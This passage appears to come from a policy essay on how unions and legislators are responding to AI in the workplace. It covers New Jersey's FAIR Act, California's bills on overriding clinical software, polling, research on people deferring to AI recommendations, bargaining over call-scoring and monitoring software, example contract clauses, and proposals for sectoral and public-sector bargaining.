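The New Jersey State AFL-CIO is backing a much stronger bill, the Fair AI Regulations at Work Act (S4075 in the Senate and A4981 in the Assembly). It launched its campaign in Trenton on September 24, 2026, with the bill's prime Senate sponsor, Andrew Zwicker. *Trenton Tackles AI in the Workplace as AFL-CIO Launches FAIR Act Campaign* (Pizarro, 2026) calls Zwicker the legislature's "go-to guy for AI". Neither version had left committee by September 27, according to *Not Fired by a Robot* (Gelman, 2026), a workers' compensation lawyer's section-by-section account of the bill. The legislature's session runs until January 2028, so the bill could still advance.

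The bill would forbid employment decisions based "exclusively or determinatively" on AI output. The word "determinatively" would cover a manager's click to approve the software's recommendation, because the recommendation still settled the outcome. It would probably also cover the one-minute check of the scanner log. Reviewers would need training and the authority to override the system.

The picker would also get 60 days' notice before the warehouse introduced the software, and she could access her data and appeal to a human reviewer. An independent assessor would examine the system first and file a report in a public registry. The warehouse could not punish her for missing a quota it had not disclosed, or set a quota likely to contribute significantly to harming workers' health.

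She could sue for reinstatement, back pay and liquidated damages of up to 200%. If she was out of work for eight weeks at $900 a week, she would be owed $7,200 in back pay, plus up to $14,400 in liquidated damages if courts measured them against that sum. The vendor would be jointly liable, so she could recover from either company. No contract could waive these rights, whereas SB 947 lets a union do so if its contract provides other protection from algorithmic management.

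The bill's breadth will make it harder to pass. It combines these rules with limits on monitoring, data security duties and at least a year's severance for public employees displaced by AI. It would also subject small employers with simple tools to notice and audit requirements, which is part of what Newsom disliked in SB 7. Even if the governor signed it, employers would have 18 months to prepare.

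### Overriding AI in patient care

Workers First demands a right to override AI. The AFL-CIO's Resolution 8 applies this demand to medicine, saying that licensed professionals should keep the right to override "any clinical decision made by AI algorithms" without employer retribution.

Software might warn a nurse that a patient has sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If she examines him, correctly decides he is dehydrated and does not start the sepsis protocol, she spares him unnecessary treatment, and punishing her would teach other nurses to obey bad alerts. But a hospital has to be able to discipline a nurse who skips the examination and wrongly dismisses the alert. Read literally, the word "any" in Resolution 8 would protect both nurses, which no hospital could safely accept.

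California's AB 2575 dealt with this problem sensibly. Its final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026), barred retaliation "based solely on" a worker's override of clinical software or reliance on it. The worker still had to meet the standard of care, but a hospital policy of always deferring to the software could not count as part of that duty. The bill also addressed liability, which Resolution 8 opposes placing on workers. A developer or hospital could not escape responsibility for a harmful output by arguing that a nurse's failure to override it broke the chain of causation.

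The California Hospital Association's *AB 2575 (Ortega, D-Hayward)* objected that hospitals could not have acted against a worker who overrode the software "even when a patient is harmed". That overstates the bill, because a hospital could still have disciplined a nurse for failing to examine the patient. But she might have claimed that she was really disciplined for the override, and the hospital would then have had to answer her complaint to the labor commissioner. Newsom vetoed AB 2575.

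On the same day, he signed AB 1979, which the California Nurses Association sponsored. According to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), the April version would have required health facilities to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on software output. The enacted version, as given in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), requires them to take "reasonable steps" so that licensed providers retain "the ability to exercise independent professional judgment". It also bars AI from independently performing clinical functions that require a license.

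A hospital that punished every override would probably violate the first rule, since a nurse who expects punishment has little practical ability to use her judgment. But the new AI provisions do not ban retaliation and give her no right to file her own complaint. Johnson (2026) sums up the governor's decisions in its headline, *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, but on clinical overrides labor did not get the protection a nurse would most need.

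### Polls of workers and voters

Unions point to polls to show that these demands are popular. The School Leader's *Voters Demand AI Guardrails and Trust Labor to Lead* reports a poll by the federation and Data for Progress, a progressive polling organization. Eighty-five percent of respondents agreed that workers must know if AI is monitoring them, and 79% said employers shouldn't use AI without meaningful human oversight. Seventy-eight percent thought workers should share in the profits AI creates, and 72% wanted workers to have a voice in how employers introduce it.

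These figures appear to come from a different poll than the one Shuler cited at the National Press Club. Her poll covered workers and showed even higher support for disclosure of AI monitoring, while The School Leader describes the Data for Progress respondents as voters. The School Leader's summary gives no sample size, dates or full question wording, so the two sets of results should not be combined.

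The support is broad enough that better wording would probably not turn it into opposition. But few people would oppose making oversight meaningful, and the reported questions do not mention costs. The results are little evidence of whether voters prefer the narrow review in SB 947 or the audits and lawsuits in the FAIR Act.

### Bias, cost and deference to the machine

Critics point out that human managers are biased too, and that tested software may do better. There is good evidence that managers' discretion can make decisions worse. *Discretion in Hiring* (Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skill service workers. New hires stayed about 15% longer after the firms began using the test. Managers who overruled its recommendations more often ended up with workers who left sooner.

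This is a real problem for a general right of human override in hiring, but less of one for dismissal, where a reviewer can learn facts the software lacks, such as the blocked aisle. The study also measured how long people stayed, not whether the firms treated applicants fairly.

One clear advantage of software is that an auditor can run the same résumé through it thousands of times with different names, but an employer benefits only if somebody runs the test. The Workers First principles, the No Robot Bosses Act and the FAIR Act all call for testing, but SB 947 does not.

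Employers also object to the extra work. The law firm Crowell & Moring, writing about an earlier version of SB 947, warned that requiring human involvement and corroborating evidence would arguably limit the efficiency gains from automated tools. Reviewing dismissals would take little time. A warehouse that fired 100 people a year on software's advice and spent half an hour reviewing each case would need 50 hours of managers' time. Spending ten minutes reviewing each of 5,000 automated warnings would take more than 800 additional hours. The warehouse could reduce that time by issuing fewer warnings, which the federation would count as a benefit.

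The most serious objection is that reviewers tend to defer to AI recommendations. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington asked 528 people to screen résumés for 16 occupations using simulated AI recommendations. The candidates were equally qualified but differed in race, which participants could infer from names and membership in affinity groups. Without AI, or with unbiased recommendations, people chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations favored one race, people favored it too, in up to 90% of cases. Some followed the biased recommendations even when they thought the recommendations were poor.

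Managers deciding on a dismissal would probably defer to the AI less than the experiment's participants did. The candidates in the experiment were equally qualified, so participants had no strong reason to reject the AI's choice. A record of a blocked aisle would give a manager a strong reason, but only if he sees it. An employer could show him the shift record and the picker's account, and have him write down his own view, before he sees the software's recommendation. It could also include some old cases with known errors to check whether reviewers catch them. SB 947 requires none of this. The FAIR Act's trained reviewers would be an improvement, but training may not be enough if they still see the recommendation first.

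## Bargaining over workplace technology

A union contract could give the warehouse picker the review that SB 947 does not. It could bar the warehouse from firing anyone over a pick rate until a supervisor has checked the aisle and heard the worker's side, and the union could make the warehouse prove that the supervisor did so. This is much of why the AFL-CIO puts bargaining first among its Workers First principles. Ed Wytkind, then interim director of its Technology Institute, called bargaining "one of the best tools available to manage this transition" in The Verge's *Major federation of unions calls for ‘worker-centered AI’ future*.

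Workers often know things about a job that managers and software vendors miss. For example, some call centers use software that checks whether agents follow a script. In a statement that Senator Schumer's office published, Ameenah Salaam of the Communications Workers of America (CWA), an AFL-CIO affiliate, said these scripts often recommend wrong solutions that may violate company policy. An agent who follows the script can then get into trouble. Agents would notice the bad advice within days, but the executive who bought the software might never hear about it.

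A contract is also enforceable. A union that thinks the employer has broken it can file a grievance, and if the two sides can't settle, an outside arbitrator makes a binding decision. According to CWA's *It's in Your Contract*, journalists at Politico won an arbitration case over AI tools that management had introduced without following the safeguards in their contract. A worker who relies on a state law, by contrast, depends on the labor commissioner to take up her complaint. But the union normally decides which grievances go to arbitration, so a worker whose union thinks her case is weak may have no remedy under the contract.

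Employers worry that bargaining will slow them down. MIT Sloan (2026) describes talks on AI between the health care company Kaiser Permanente and its unions, in which managers stressed the need to adopt AI quickly. But both sides recognized that leaving workers out often causes the delays managers want to avoid.

### Decisions, effects and consultation

The National Labor Relations Act requires an employer to bargain in good faith over pay, hours and working conditions, but it does not require the two sides to agree. If they reach a genuine deadlock over something the contract does not cover, the employer can generally put its last offer into effect.

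Decisional bargaining covers whether the employer will adopt a system and how the system will work. Effects bargaining covers the consequences once the employer has decided to adopt it, such as retraining, severance pay or the use of scores in discipline. In consultation, the employer listens to workers but makes the decision itself. CWA's contract with Accenture at Local 9009, for example, creates a committee of two managers and two employees chosen by the union, which meets every quarter to discuss feedback on workplace tools.

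CWA's *Identifying and Addressing Workplace AI* tells locals that the kind of bargaining they can demand depends on their contract and the technology. In 1981 the Supreme Court held that an employer had to bargain over the effects of closing part of its business for economic reasons, but not over the decision itself. A company that replaced its agents with a chatbot would probably invoke that ruling. But the National Labor Relations Board held in 1997 that employers must bargain over installing hidden cameras, because cameras can lead to workers losing their jobs and are not central to how a company runs its business. The same reasoning gives a union a strong claim to bargain over the decision to install monitoring software that scores its members.

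German law goes further by letting a works council, the elected body that represents employees within a company, block technology that can monitor them until it and the employer agree or an arbitration panel decides. Equitable Growth's *Boosting U.S. worker power and voice in the AI-enabled workplace* argues that stronger worker voice leads companies to use AI to complement workers' skills, and uses Deutsche Telekom as a case study.

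### Call-scoring software in the middle of a contract

Suppose a call center's contract with a CWA local has two years left. The company announces software that will score every call for tone, pace and adherence to the script. Agents who stay in the bottom tenth for three months will face discipline.

The local first asks for information, perhaps using the template in CWA's bargaining toolkit. It needs to know what the software records, who sees the scores and how often the software misjudges a call. It should also ask whether the errors vary with an agent's accent, since Salaam reported complaints that such systems fail to recognize certain pronunciations. The company must hand over information the union needs to bargain or enforce the contract. If the company objects that the vendor's methods are secret, it must still seek a compromise, such as letting the union's expert examine the software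 under a confidentiality agreement.

The local should demand bargaining at the same time, because a union that waits too long can lose the right to bargain. The company may reply that nothing important has changed, since supervisors have always listened to calls. That would be a good argument if the software only replaced an old recording system. But if supervisors used to hear five of an agent's calls a month and the software scores 1,200, an error rate of 2% would give her 24 wrong scores a month. The rule on discipline is also new.

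The company's better defense is a management-rights clause, which lists decisions the employer can make on its own. A contract between the security officers' union NUSPO and Costa Security Services reserves "the use of video surveillance equipment and electronic monitoring equipment" to Costa. With that wording in its own contract, the call center could probably install the software without bargaining over the decision.

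Many clauses are vaguer, for example reserving only a right to set "methods of operation". Whether the employer must bargain then depends on which of two legal tests applies. Under the stricter test, which the labor board readopted in December 2024, a union gives up its right to bargain only if the wording is clear and unmistakable. Under the looser test, which the board used from 2019 until then, an employer can make a change without bargaining if it falls within the general scope of the clause. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., uses the looser test, and an employer that loses before the board can always appeal there, so a union with a vague clause could win before the board and still lose in court.

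A union local has probably promised not to strike while its contract lasts. It can file a grievance if workplace software violates the contract, and it can file a charge with the National Labor Relations Board. The board may hold the charge until an arbitrator has ruled.

If the local wins, the board usually orders the company to stop using the software, bargain and compensate workers for their losses. That compensation does not cover every loss. The board ruled that Anheuser-Busch should have bargained before installing hidden cameras at a brewery, but in 2007 it refused to reinstate workers whom the cameras had caught breaking the rules.

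Most union contracts allow discipline only for just cause, meaning a fair and adequate reason. An agent fired for low scores has a better case under that standard than a worker caught on film, because a score is only an estimate of the agent's performance. An arbitrator who found the scores unreliable could reinstate the agent with back pay, even if the company had the right to install the software.

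### What the clauses say

NLRB Research's *CBA Research Memo* (2026) collects contract terms on surveillance. A language model wrote the memo, which warns that it may contain errors, so a negotiator should check the wording against the contracts. The table gives four of the memo's examples.

| Subject | Union and employer | Wording | Limits of the clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | UAW Local 42 and Volkswagen, Chattanooga | "advance notice thereof to the Union and the employees" | Applies to new company rules in general; the union can challenge a rule as unreasonable |
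| Computer monitoring | CWA Local 9009 and Accenture | No "keystroke or mouse monitoring programs to track or assess an Employee" | Does not mention call scoring |
| Location tracking | Plumbers and Pipefitters Local 483 and the National Fire Sprinkler Association | "No company app / program that is capable of GPS location and/or tracking" | Covers workers' own phones and devices, not company vehicles |
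| Use of data | Air traffic controllers' union NATCA and the Federal Aviation Administration | "used solely for monitoring compliance with information security regulations and policies" | Covers data from union representatives' use of equipment |

The sprinkler clause shows how closely a contract can fit the job. It still allows timecard apps on a worker's phone if they cannot track location or stamp the time. A state legislature is unlikely to write a rule that specific.

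Good clauses on discipline are harder to find. The memo says the NATCA contract bans using footage as the only basis for discipline, but the contract language it quotes contains no such ban. A better-known example comes from the Teamsters, who left the federation in 2005. Their national contract with UPS has barred the company from firing a driver solely on GPS data, except for dishonesty. However, a manager could add one late arrival to the driver's file and argue that the GPS data was no longer the only reason.

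AFSCME's *Electronic Monitoring and Surveillance in the Workplace*, a set of training slides, suggests contract language that addresses this problem. It starts with a clause from an unnamed contract that lets managers use camera footage to discipline workers. The union's additions would extend the clause to all electronic monitoring, forbid the sale of workers' data and require bargaining before any expansion. They would also require independent verification of anything a system infers about a worker and bar managers from using it as "the sole basis for discipline". AFSCME names no employer that has accepted this wording. Politico's contract requires human oversight when AI assists with newsgathering, but that protects the quality of the reporting and has little to do with how managers evaluate reporters.

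The Machinists' union (IAM) advises its negotiators to ask first for a ban on surveillance. Its *Protecting Worker Privacy Electronic Surveillance Contract Language* also offers clauses on notice and data use in case the employer insists on surveillance.

A union's gains also depend on how much pressure it can apply. Staff at the National Abortion Hotline won protections against AI after a 24-hour strike, according to CWA. More than 25 years ago, CWA struck Bell Atlantic, now Verizon, for 18 days over issues that included stress from new technology. CWA also says its NewsGuild units have ratified 58 contracts with language on AI in newsrooms. Many of those terms concern journalism and job security, so the total is a poor measure of how many journalists are protected from monitoring.

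### The Department for Professional Employees

The federation's Department for Professional Employees (DPE) helps affiliates write clauses like these. Its staff review professionals' contracts, collect the best wording by topic and train negotiators. DPE's *Resources* page gives student loan repayment as an example of an emerging issue for which it offers sample language, but does not mention AI, monitoring or automated decisions. The page says many of these materials are available only to affiliates, so affiliates may get much more help on these subjects than outsiders can see.

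In July 2024, DPE issued a statement on the strike by video game performers in the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. The dispute concerned AI copies of the performers' voices and movements, rather than monitoring of workers or automated decisions about them. The performers wanted control over the copies, and the contract they ratified a year later requires consent and disclosure for them.

DPE's emphasis on professional integrity is relevant to automated decisions. A performer wants to help decide what a copy of her voice says, and a nurse wants to act on her own examination of a patient. Both are responsible for work that software might take out of their control. The argument is less useful to warehouse pickers, who complain that the software measures them unfairly.

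### What union members know about their contracts

The best evidence on how common these clauses are comes from Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, who also ran the 2024 survey on monitoring. For Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026), he had YouGov survey 1,634 union members in January and February 2025. The members reported whether their contracts required the employer to do any of six things, such as notify workers before introducing new tracking tools or let them dispute decisions based on the data.

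Thirty-eight percent reported at least one such term, and 42% did not know whether they had any. Notice was the most common term, at 23%, while only 12% reported a right to correct data. The true share could be well above 38% if many of those who didn't know had such terms, or lower if some members misremembered their contracts.

Members who reported a contract term were more likely to say that they understood how tracking tools affected their jobs (about three-quarters of a point higher on a five-point scale) and that they had meaningful input into technology at work (a full point higher). The differences shrank to 0.55 and 0.75 points after Hertel-Fernandez adjusted for workers' characteristics, sector and union, according to an Equitable Growth appendix.

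The contracts may not have caused these large differences. Members who attend meetings are more likely to know their contract's terms and to feel that they have a say. The survey covers one point in time and relies on members' accounts, which were not checked against the contracts. Reading the contracts before surveying members would let researchers separate the effect of a clause from the effect of knowing about it. Limits on data collection had no apparent link with understanding or input, although workers might value such limits without feeling more influential.

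Surprisingly, among members who remembered when their union last negotiated, 51% of those with contracts from 2021 or earlier reported a term on tracking, compared with 36% of those with contracts from 2024 or 2025. Only 158 people were in the older group, so this is weak evidence that unions have become less successful at negotiating such terms. AFSCME seems to have misread the 51% figure, since its slides state that half of these terms were in place before 2022. Based on the survey's numbers, the share is closer to a quarter.

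Hertel-Fernandez's 2024 survey found that union members were 33% more likely than other workers to report regular automated monitoring, and 82% more likely to report that software regularly assigned their schedules and tasks. Employers might monitor union members more. The gap might also arise because unions are more common in large organizations, which monitor more whether or not they have a union. Or union members might be more aware of monitoring because their contracts require employers to disclose it. If that explains most of the gap, nonunion workers are under more surveillance than they realize.

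### Workers without a union

The main objection to relying on bargaining is that few workers can do it. Unions represent 11.2% of American workers, according to Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026), and only 4.4% of those in computer occupations and 1.1% in finance. Even if the overall share doubled, more than three-quarters of workers would have no union contract.

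The Technology Institute proposes making unions easier to form. On November 30, 2026, it joined the Economic Policy Institute and two other groups in publishing *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*. The report calls for bills like the Protecting the Right to Organize (PRO) Act, which would ban meetings where workers are required to listen to their employer's views on unions and introduce civil penalties for breaking labor law. Penalties would matter for the call center, which currently risks little more than an order to bargain. But the PRO Act is a general labor bill, and a union formed under it would still have to win a clause on call scoring. The Economic Policy Institute's *A worker-centered approach to policy in the era of AI* also suggests that Congress clarify workers' right to bargain over AI, which could settle some disputes about vague management-rights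 clauses.

Lynn Rhinehart (2026), the federation's former general counsel, points out in *Building Toward Sectoral Bargaining* that Republicans have repeatedly blocked such legislation. She also argues that President Trump has destroyed the independence of the labor board. A stronger duty to bargain would do little for workers if the board did not enforce it.

Sectoral bargaining would reach many more people because unions and employers would negotiate terms for a whole industry or occupation. A call center agent could be covered even if her own workplace had never voted for a union. The PRO Act does not include sectoral bargaining, and federal labor law prevents states from trying it for most private employees. The Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy* proposes that Congress lift that preemption for bargaining with multiple employers over AI and related technologies.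 Another option is an industry standards board, on which representatives of workers, employers and the public recommend or set minimum terms.

States have more freedom to set bargaining rules for ride-hailing drivers, whom companies treat as independent contractors outside the federal law. In 2026 Illinois became the third state in two years to create a bargaining system for these drivers, according to the Center for American Progress. Automated decisions matter to them because an app can deactivate their accounts.

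Sectoral bargaining loses some of the workplace knowledge that makes bargaining attractive. Negotiators for a whole industry could require a person to listen to a call before an agent is disciplined for it, but they would not know that one company's script gives wrong advice. Small employers would also object to rules negotiated mainly by large ones. An industry agreement could address much of this by setting minimum standards and leaving the details to local bargaining where a union exists.

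### Public employees and public purchasing

The National Labor Relations Act does not cover public employees. State law determines whether state and local workers can bargain, and some states forbid it. The Center for American Progress and the Economic Policy Institute support the Public Service Freedom to Negotiate Act, a federal bill to strengthen these workers' rights.

Federal workers bargain under a separate law, which lets an agency choose whether to negotiate over the "technology, methods, and means of performing work". Unions can still insist on bargaining over procedures and over arrangements for workers harmed by a change, which is similar to effects bargaining. In March 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that removed even these rights at many agencies under a national security exception. An affected agency could then install call-scoring software without negotiating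 over how managers used the scores.

The federation also wants workers involved before a product is finished. AFL-CIO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls for their input during research, development and deployment as well as at the bargaining table. Early involvement is practical because a vendor can change a design much more cheaply than a customer can change a finished product. In December 2023 the federation and Microsoft announced a partnership meant to bring workers' views into AI development, but this kind of partnership is a form of consultation. CWA's contracts at Microsoft give workers a firmer commitment by requiring the company to notify the union when AI affects its members' work.

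Public purchasing could have more influence on vendors, and it doesn't depend on whether public employees can bargain. A state could refuse to buy call-scoring software unless it shows agents which parts of a call lowered their scores and lets managers turn off individual rankings. A vendor that built those features for the state could offer them to private call centers at little extra cost. The state would have to consult the agents before inviting bids, because changing the software after signing the contract would probably cost extra.
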